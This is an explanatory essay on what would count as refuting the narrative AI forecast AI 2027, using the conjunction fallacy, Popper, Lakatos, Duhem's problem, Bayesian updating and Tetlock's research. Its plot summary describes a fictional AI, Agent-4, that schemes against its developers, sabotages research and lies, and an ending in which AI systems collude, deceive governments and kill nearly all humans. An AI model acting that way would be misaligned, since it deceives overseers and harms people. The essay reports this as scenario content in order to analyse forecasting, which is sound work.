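# What would count as refuting a detailed narrative forecast of AI development

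## What a narrative forecast is, and what AI 2027 predicts

A narrative forecast is a dated sequence of concrete events that its author offers as a guess at what will happen. The best-known example about artificial intelligence is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Its five authors work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In their story, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and by the end of that year have superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

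A story with that many details is bound to get some wrong, so one wrong detail is hardly enough to discredit it. But if no error could discredit it, it would contain no predictions. The difficulty is working out which errors count against a narrative forecast, and how much.

### Kinds of forecast

The AI Futures Project has made several quite different sorts of statement about the future, and readers often mistake one for another.

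A probability forecast gives the chance of a defined event. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That estimate does not specify how such AI would arrive, who would build it or what would happen next.

A model projection is what a model calculates from chosen inputs, and the people who run the model need not believe it. For example, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in January 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the group's own model projected. He expected AI that matches top experts across the board about a year and a half earlier than the model projected, because the model left out the automation of hardware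 research and of the wider economy.

A planning scenario describes a future that people use to test their plans, without claiming that it is likely. Officers who game out a war over Taiwan, for example, are not predicting one by doing so. Other stories are proposals, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and Axios described as a prescription for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argues that Plan A is not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. The arrival of superintelligence in 2029 would therefore not refute Plan A, though it would mean that the world had failed to follow it.

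A narrative forecast has the form of a planning scenario but also claims to predict what will happen. The foreword to *AI 2027* says "Our goal is predictive accuracy," but acknowledges that concreteness "means depicting one of many possible futures." Accuracy and concreteness conflict because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland accepted this tradeoff in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. He said the aim was a story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, even if a particular detail was unlikely.

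He also noted that a forecast built from the likeliest step at each point can describe an unlikely, unusually calm future. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an author who always writes down the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thought that he and his co-authors had probably still included too few strange events.

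The two endings of *AI 2027* make different claims. The authors first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the "slowdown" ending by asking what would most likely have led to humans staying in control. The "slowdown" ending is therefore closer to a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that things go well. The authors do not recommend this ending as a plan.

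### The story

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the public gets access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. They botch many tasks, while specialised coding agents begin to change programming. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China, which is short of chips, starts to nationalise its AI research and gather its computing power at one guarded site. Late in 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

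In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and by June most of the company's human researchers can no longer usefully contribute. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it, because training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty. It plans to make its successor serve it. Researchers find signs of sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. In October, with the leading Chinese company two months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using the model.

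In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the US government's trust and in 2028 directs a boom in robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that is really a bargain between themselves, under which a joint successor will replace them both. In mid-2030 that successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shut it down and return to models that reason in readable English. The President gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. An aligned model follows in January 2028. China's AI is still misaligned, and the US and China strike a deal. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing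 AI 2027* that successful alignment would by default leave power with at most a few dozen technology executives and US officials.

### How the authors made it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had published a shorter scenario of the same type in 2021. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them readable.

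The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the result and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and other actors and decide move by move what each would do. More than 100 people gave comments, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or technical work.

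Alongside the story, they published five research supplements: on computing power, on timelines (when AI will automate coding), on takeoff (how fast AI advances after that), on the goals AI systems might acquire, and on security. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on calculations made beforehand. They did most of the work on computing power early and used the numbers in the story. For AI goals, they listed hypotheses and picked the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, and moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. These two supplements therefore mostly explained the authors' reasoning, though the takeoff work did affect the spacing of the milestones.

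The year in AI 2027's title comes from what Kokotajlo expected when the writing began, before the supplementary timelines model existed. A mistake in that model removes a reason to believe the date, but it does not show that the date came from the mistake.

### Time horizon, uplift and the milestones

Much of the later argument about *AI 2027* depends on a few measures. The first is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate completes four out of five tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes to do them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, had found that the time horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* argues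 that if the trend kept speeding up, then by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years.

However, nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate a programmer's job, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up work. If a programmer finishes in one day with AI what would otherwise take two, the coding uplift is 2. An uplift figure means little unless it specifies the work, because "AI makes us ten times faster" could refer to coding, research labour or overall AI progress, and these claims have very different implications. In the story, by March 2027 OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes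 only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. By June algorithmic progress is running at ten times its unaided rate. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up, so overall progress runs at roughly (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times the old rate; AI 2027 gives about five.

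Three milestones mark how far automation has gone. *AI 2027* used the name Superhuman AI Researcher, with a slightly different definition, and the AI Futures Project adopted the names Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI later. The last column therefore gives each milestone's nearest equivalent in the story. The first definition comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the other two come from Lifland and colleagues.

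| Milestone | Meaning | Example | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Forced to choose, the company lays off its engineers and keeps its coding agents | March 2027, under the name "superhuman coder" |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human research team without AI | A laboratory with no human scientists outpaces one with the world's best scientists and no AI | August 2027 |
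| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system drafts contracts, reads scans and designs chips as well as the leading specialists in each field | By December 2027, when superintelligence arrives |

*Takeoff* is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the story's takeoff as taking place over the course of 2027; on the dates above, it lasts nine months. Its length and its start date are separate predictions. If AI automated coding in 2027 but superintelligence didn't follow until 2037, the story would be right about the start and badly wrong about the length. The reverse would be true if a nine-month takeoff began in 2031.

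### Written off in January, revived in November

In January 2026 newspapers wrote as if the forecast's lead author had taken it back. A Guardian article, which appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade site TechCentral.ie headlined its report *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's statement that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that "around 2030" was now the better guess. The AI Futures Project did not deny that its dates had moved later, but it complained that reporters had compared its old most likely year with a new median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%.

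Ten months later, on November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues again forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They changed their forecast mainly because of a METR estimate of how fast one leading company was progressing.

The story had not changed, apart from a few dated notes and a corrected graph. If the slow progress of 2025 had refuted it, one company's speed in the autumn of 2026 should not have been enough to make it credible again. Either the slow progress was weaker evidence against the story than the headlines implied, or events happening later than predicted could never have refuted it.

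## Why one wrong detail does not refute a story, and what does

A story is true as a whole only if every detail in it is true. Suppose a story has 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 come true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. On average four will fail, so an author who gets four wrong has done as well as expected.

In a real story, many details share a cause, so they tend to come true or fail together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI progress is fast and a 30% chance that it is slow, and that each detail has a 95% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Each detail is still 80% likely overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8), but the chance that all 20 come true is about 25%, compared with 1.2% if the details were independent. On average, one detail will be wrong if progress is fast and eleven if it is slow.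 A reader who counted exactly one error could therefore be nearly certain that progress had been fast, so in this example a single error is evidence for the story's main assumption, fast progress.

Strict falsification, where one false detail makes the whole story false, is therefore close to guaranteed. With independent details it was 98.8% certain before anything happened, and it would have been at least as certain if the author had understood nothing about AI. An outcome that is bound to occur either way cannot separate a good forecast from a bad one. (Readers' instincts often run the other way: in experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people judge a more detailed story to be the more probable one.)

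### Multiplying the steps

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same arithmetic against the forecast in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He assumed, generously in his view, that the darker ending needed eight things to happen and that each had a 5% chance. Multiplying those chances gives about 4 in 100 billion.

Marcus treated the eight steps as independent "for simplicity", but he also complained that they were not, writing that if AI agents that are great at research arrive late, everything after them moves back. Suppose instead that the first step has a 5% chance and that each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The product is then about 0.04%, which is still small but ten million times larger than his figure. The 50% is only an illustration, but it shows how much of his result came from assuming independence.

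Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a case where this reasoning went wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to 2% at best. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

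Arbital's entry accepts that a low figure in August might have been reasonable, but faults the probabilities given to the later stages. A candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that far for an event they are only imagining. They also give middling probabilities to most things, so listing more stages can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero. And they forget that some stages can be skipped. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

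*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each only a 10% chance arrives at a 65% chance of disaster overall.

*AI 2027* could reach its main conclusion without some of its stages. In the story, Chinese spies steal an AI model in February 2027, and the theft matters because it keeps the race close. If no theft occurred and China caught up through its own research, the leading American company would face much the same pressure. The theft is an *illustrative detail*, a specific event or number that an author could replace without changing the main conclusion. A *load-bearing assumption* is a claim whose failure would force the main conclusion to change. One example is that AI can take over most of the work of AI research, since otherwise there would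 be no superintelligence by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote, "If any single step doesn't transpire, the entire scenario falls apart," which is true of the exact scenario. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as he does, estimates the chance of that whole story, even with better numbers. The chance that its load-bearing assumptions hold could be far higher.

### The most likely path is not a typical path

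An author who tries to limit errors by writing the most likely event at every step will produce a strange story, because over many steps some unlikely events almost always happen. If a train is on time nine days in ten, the single most likely record over 100 days is 100 punctual days, but the chance of that record is only about 1 in 38,000. Any particular record with ten late days is much less likely still, but there are about 17 trillion such records, and together they have a 13% chance. The actual record will almost certainly include several late days, and nobody can say in advance which days they will be.

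Events in politics and technology behave similarly. A kind of upheaval with a 3% chance of happening each month will probably happen at least once in 33 months. If there are three independent kinds, such as a war, a serious AI accident and a sudden change in the law, each with that 3% chance, the chance that none happens in 33 months is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. At least one upheaval is therefore very likely over the whole period, even though calm is the most likely outcome in any given month.

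This was Lifland's defence of the strange events in *AI 2027*, though he told AXRP that each one gives critics an easy target, because that exact event probably won't occur. His defence works for kinds of event. A forecast that includes some thefts, leaks and near-crises is more realistic than one with none, and it is fair to grade the forecast on whether upheavals of that size happen about as often as it predicts.

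But an author could excuse any error by calling the event a sample. Lifland limited this excuse by saying that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely about timing, misalignment and the government's involvement. They also filled in finer details that they knew were improbable, such as the misaligned AI's exact goals. Speaking from memory, he put the chance that they had picked the right goals at perhaps 10 or 20%.

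### Risky predictions and shared blame

Karl Popper (1962) explained why such limits matter in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He once told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once using his theory, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any case this way. If a man pushed a child into the water, Adler could say that he felt inferior and needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and if a man jumped in to save the child, Adler could say that he needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue.

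Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Nobody without the theory would have expected this shift. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had not found it, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, and that a good theory rules out some outcomes. He also held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". People can always save a failed theory by adding an assumption afterwards, but doing so makes it less scientific.

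By this standard, *AI 2027* does much better than a forecast that AI will have large effects on society, which hardly any future could contradict. But the number of outcomes a story rules out is a poor guide to how likely its main claims were to fail. A committee vote of 7–3 instead of 6–4 would contradict *AI 2027* but would not matter to anybody. The prediction that AI would get better at coding during 2026 concerned something important, but so many people expected it that the forecast deserves little credit for getting it right.

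A failed prediction also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how the French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point early in the twentieth century. He argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions, such as ones about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the error could be in the hypothesis or in any of those assumptions. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on whether light travels faster in air or in water. Light was faster in air, contrary to the theory that light is a stream of particles, but Duhem replied that the mistake might lie in an assumption about how water acts on the particles. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, and held that a person can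 keep any belief by changing enough of the others.

Astronomers have both succeeded and failed with this sort of rescue. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. That led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

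Suppose that March 2027 passes and no AI can do the work of a programmer. *AI 2027* reached that date by assuming, among other things, that AI's time horizon would keep growing at an accelerating rate, that success on test tasks would carry over to real jobs, that companies would get the chips they wanted, and that nobody would deliberately slow down. We could not tell from the failure alone which assumption was false. But the philosopher Larry Laudan argued, in answer to Quine, that a way of rescuing a theory can be logically possible without being reasonable. For example, it would be unreasonable to blame a chip shortage if the chips had arrived on schedule.

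Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, proposed a way to tell when it is reasonable to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. He held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they routinely adjust when predictions fail. He thought they were right to do this, since every theory faces results that it cannot explain. Theories, he said, "are born refuted and die refuted." He judged a programme by what its adjustments lead to. In a *progressive* programme, they lead to surprising predictions that come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did so 72 years later, after both men were dead. In a *degenerating* programme, people adjust their assumptions only to catch up with facts they already know. Lakatos thought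 Marxism was degenerating because Marxists had an explanation for every failed prediction and had never successfully predicted anything surprising.

The dates, names and votes in a narrative forecast belong to what Lakatos called the protective belt, the assumptions that can be revised without giving up the core theory. Moving every date back by two years and changing nothing else would only fit the forecast to what had already happened. But if the revision also explained the delay by a shortage of computing power for experiments, and predicted from this that companies with more computing power would pull ahead by a stated amount, readers would have something new to check.

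Lakatos's standard is lenient, though. Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that he conceded scientists can defend any hard core "progressively". He also thought that a new programme might need decades to produce results. Governments deciding what to do about superintelligence in 2027 can't wait as long as physicists can, so they need a way to judge a forecast while it is still relevant to their decisions.

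### Nearer to the truth

If every detailed story is false, perhaps we should measure how false each one is. Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*. For example, there are eight planets in the solar system, so saying there are nine is wrong, but much less wrong than saying there are nine billion. Popper wanted the idea so that he could say that Einstein's theory was probably not true but was a better approximation than Newton's (quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*).

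Closeness to the truth has proved very hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes Popper's attempt, which was to compare everything that follows from each theory. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. When a story implies a falsehood, adding a truth it lacked also adds a new false consequence, the combined statement "this falsehood and that truth". By a similar argument, removing a falsehood also removes some true consequences.

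Counting only a story's true consequences does not work as a measure of how close the story is to the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would score higher than "there are nine planets", because the longer claim implies more truths. An author could then raise a false story's score by adding any details at all.

A more natural method is to list the basic features of a situation and count how many a forecast gets right. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of cold, rain and wind has one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still has three. Miller objects that the count depends on the choice of features. We can call a day "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual day is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The cold, dry, still forecast is now wrong only about the heat, while the cold, rainy,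 windy one is wrong about all three features. The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the forecasts are the same.

Those two words are contrived, but forecasts of AI run into the same problem with ordinary ones. Suppose that companies automate coding in March 2029 and reach superintelligence in December 2029, and compare *AI 2027* with an invented rival:

| Forecast | Coding automated | Superintelligence | Time between them |
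|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | March 2027 (wrong) | December 2027 (wrong) | Nine months (right) |
| Invented rival | March 2029 (right) | December 2039 (wrong) | Nearly eleven years (wrong) |

Any two of the three columns determine the third, so scoring all three would be double counting. Scoring the two dates gives two errors for *AI 2027* and one for the rival, but scoring the date of superintelligence and the time between the milestones gives one error for *AI 2027* and two for the rival.

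One reply is that some features are more basic in reality than others. Northcott (2013), in *Verisimilitude*, suggests that a model is close to the truth, roughly, if it gets the strengths of the causes at work right. That would favour the time between the milestones, since it depends on how strongly automated research speeds up further research, which is the main causal claim in *AI 2027*. I think it is right to look to causes when judging a forecast of this kind, but the hard part is still to find out how strong they are.

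### Comparing the story with a rival

One can compare how probable an event would be under each of two hypotheses. Unlike a count of errors, this comparison does not depend on how anyone divides the story into details, because equivalent descriptions of an event have the same probability.

Suppose a reader has 30% credence (degree of belief) in a story's core, meaning its load-bearing assumptions taken together, and gives the other 70% to a rival view. If the core is right, some event has a 70% chance of happening by a certain date. If the rival is right, it has a 20% chance. The date passes and the event has not happened. The core made that outcome 30% likely and the rival made it 80% likely, so the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

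(30/70) × 0.375 ≈ 0.16

Odds of 0.16 to 1 equal a probability of about 14%. If the event had happened, the ratio would have been 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and the credence would have risen to 60%.

If both hypotheses give an event the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 30% whether or not the event happens, even if it is dramatic or takes up a whole page of the story. Learning that the story contains an error somewhere also barely changes the credence. If an error was 98.8% likely with the core right and certain with the core wrong, learning that there is one lowers the credence from 30% to 29.7%.

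A fall in credence from 30% to 14% weakens a forecast but hardly refutes it. Evidence refutes a forecast when the forecast made that evidence unlikely and the evidence leaves it much less credible than its rivals. Three independent failures of the same strength would lower the credence from 30% to about 2%, which would be a refutation. If all three had the same cause, such as a delay at one chip factory, they would count for little more than one failure.

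The same method helps with Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to the moon's motion, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, which meant that the observations conflicted with the theory, but astronomers hardly minded. They kept the theory and gave up the helper assumption that effects such as tidal friction changed the Earth's rotation too little to matter.

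That looks like favouritism, but Dorling showed that it could be rational. He estimated that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the helper assumption 60%. Rival theories that would have led anyone to expect the speeding-up had only 2% of the credence that went to rivals in general. If the helper assumption is false, the observation is equally likely on Newton's theory and on its rivals. It follows that

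new odds on the theory = old odds ÷ (1 + *r* × *h*)

where *r* is that 2% share and *h* is the odds on the helper assumption, here 60/40 = 1.5. The theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%. The odds on the helper assumption fall 500-fold, which takes it from 60% to about 0.3%. Its lower starting point is not the main reason. When Dorling started it at 99%, well above the theory, it still dropped to 16.5% while the theory dropped to 75%. The theory survived because its rivals were just as embarrassed by the moon as it was.

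Dorling thought that social scientists can seldom save a theory by blaming a helper assumption, because a plausible rival has usually predicted the awkward result. Marx expected workers' living standards to decline, and nearly every competing theory implied that they would rise. AI forecasts are in the same position when progress is slow. Suppose the core of a forecast starts at 30%, the helper assumption stays at 60%, and every rival expected the result, so that *r* is 1. The core then falls to about 15%. If *r* were 2%, it would fall only to 29%. So it is reasonable to blame a helper assumption when a fast forecast misses a financial crash that nobody foresaw, but slow progress that critics predicted should substantially lower confidence in the forecast's core.

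Hartmann (2024), though sympathetic to probabilistic methods, doubts that this solution would have impressed Lakatos. Mayo objects that such calculations do not settle which hypothesis is to blame, and that scientists settle this by testing the helper assumptions separately. Her advice is practical for AI, since chip deliveries and coding test results can be checked without first deciding whether superintelligence is near. The two approaches can be combined, because testing a helper assumption separately gives a better number to use in the calculation.

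The calculation also needs a specific rival, such as the view that AI is a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades. "*AI 2027* is wrong" is too vague, because it covers both a world where superintelligence arrives a year early and one where it never arrives, and so implies no definite probability for anything in between.

Both sides also have to fix their probabilities before the event. Dorling had to guess what long-dead astronomers would have bet, but he could argue that his result held even under large changes in those guesses. We can't rely on that in a live dispute about AI. If the story's defenders say after the failure that they had really thought the event only 40% likely, the reader's credence falls from 30% to 24% instead of 14%. Critics can cheat in the same way by claiming afterwards that they had expected the failure all along. In *My AI Predictions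 for 2027*, the blogger Lunt imagined gloating over the forecast's failure at Christmas 2027, then realised that it wouldn't count unless he had published his own predictions first.

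## Why detailed stories seem more probable than they are

To judge how much an event should change their confidence in a forecast, readers need a starting probability. They will probably set it too high if they choose it just after reading a gripping story. Plausible details tend to make a prediction seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely.

### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

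In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered a question about 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations that year. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported average estimates (geometric means) of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

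Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first's, even though every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. The forecasters made it again when asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. They gave the fall alone an average chance of 0.22%, but those asked about the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices gave 0.36%.

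Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that because each forecaster saw only one version of the question, the first group could not have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion. But mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a real route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman concluded only that people overrate events that fit a good story, or underrate events that don't, or both. Similarly, a reader who thinks superintelligence more likely after finishing *AI 2027* may have been misled by the details or may have learned of a route to it that is worth taking seriously.

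Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this error because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. A diplomatic break would be fairly likely if Russia invaded Poland, and that higher probability raises their estimate for the pair. To test the importance of the causal link, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer, which cannot be right. When the age was that of an unrelated Mr G., and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

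Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive also tends to make an act seem more probable, if the motive is plausible but would not have occurred to the reader. Students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude, from most to least likely. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. Among students whose version added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked the killing as more likely. *AI 2027* supplies such explanations throughout. The theft of Agent-2 helps to explain why the race is close, and the close race helps to explain why the committee votes to continue.

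To test whether people make this error merely because they misunderstand the word "probable", Tversky and Kahneman let 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students bet on it.

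These rates do not measure how often people make the error in ordinary life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it. They also found ways to reduce it. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and then what percentage both were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher answer to the second question. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when the questions asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage. With both changes, it was 11%.

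According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. Superintelligence in 2027 has no frequency, because 2027 happens only once, but a reader can still imagine 100 futures that all begin in April 2025. If AI automates coding by the end of 2027 in 40 of them, and superintelligence follows within nine months in 15 of those 40, the reader cannot give the whole of *AI 2027* more than a 15% chance, however convincing it seemed.

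### Listing the ways something could happen

A long chain of steps and a list of separate routes to the same outcome are both sources of false confidence. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people think it more likely that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Splitting an event into cases like this is called *unpacking*.

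In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the *support*, measures how strong the evidence for each description seems. Suppose that "AI takes over the world by 2040" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has a support of 9. The judged probability is 10%. A writer now unpacks the takeover into a race between companies, a theft by a foreign state and an AI that deceives its developers. If that doubles its support to 2, the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A critic then unpacks the alternative into chip shortages, strict laws and a technical plateau. If that doubles its support to 18, the judged probability returns to 10%.

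Judged probabilities add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, as the formula requires. With three or more, people compare each one in turn with a vague "everything else", and the total tends to exceed 100%. This happens even when people have no reason to treat the researcher's question as a hint about what is likely. Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children, and the estimates still added up to more than 100%.

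Support theory applies to criticism of a forecast as well as to the forecast itself. Marcus's list of eight things that must happen for *AI 2027* to come true is also a list of eight ways it could fail. Reading the list would make failure seem more likely than just being told that the story might not come true, even to someone who never multiplied the probabilities. A reader who has seen a detailed story from only one side should expect to be somewhat biased towards that side.

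### Experts imagine the break-up of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wide range of futures cures overconfidence, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had political experts work through scenarios about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's account in Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterward the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

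Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the scenario exercises harmed their forecasts more, especially those of foxes who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs scoffed at the stranger scenarios, which in this case protected them.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more among experts than among dilettantes, who were educated professionals from other fields. The effect was also larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and the probability totals became worse as the scenarios became more detailed. When confronted with their inconsistent totals, hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise,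 while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it.

Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the Canadian total back to 100% and lower an outcome rated at 40% to about 25%. But if the exercise inflated estimates for scenarios of change more than estimates for the status quo, the estimates for change would still be too high after this correction. *AI 2027* depicts drastic change in great detail, and many of the people who discuss it are specialists, so Tetlock's results suggest lowering their estimates of its probability by more than lay readers' estimates for a less dramatic and less detailed forecast.

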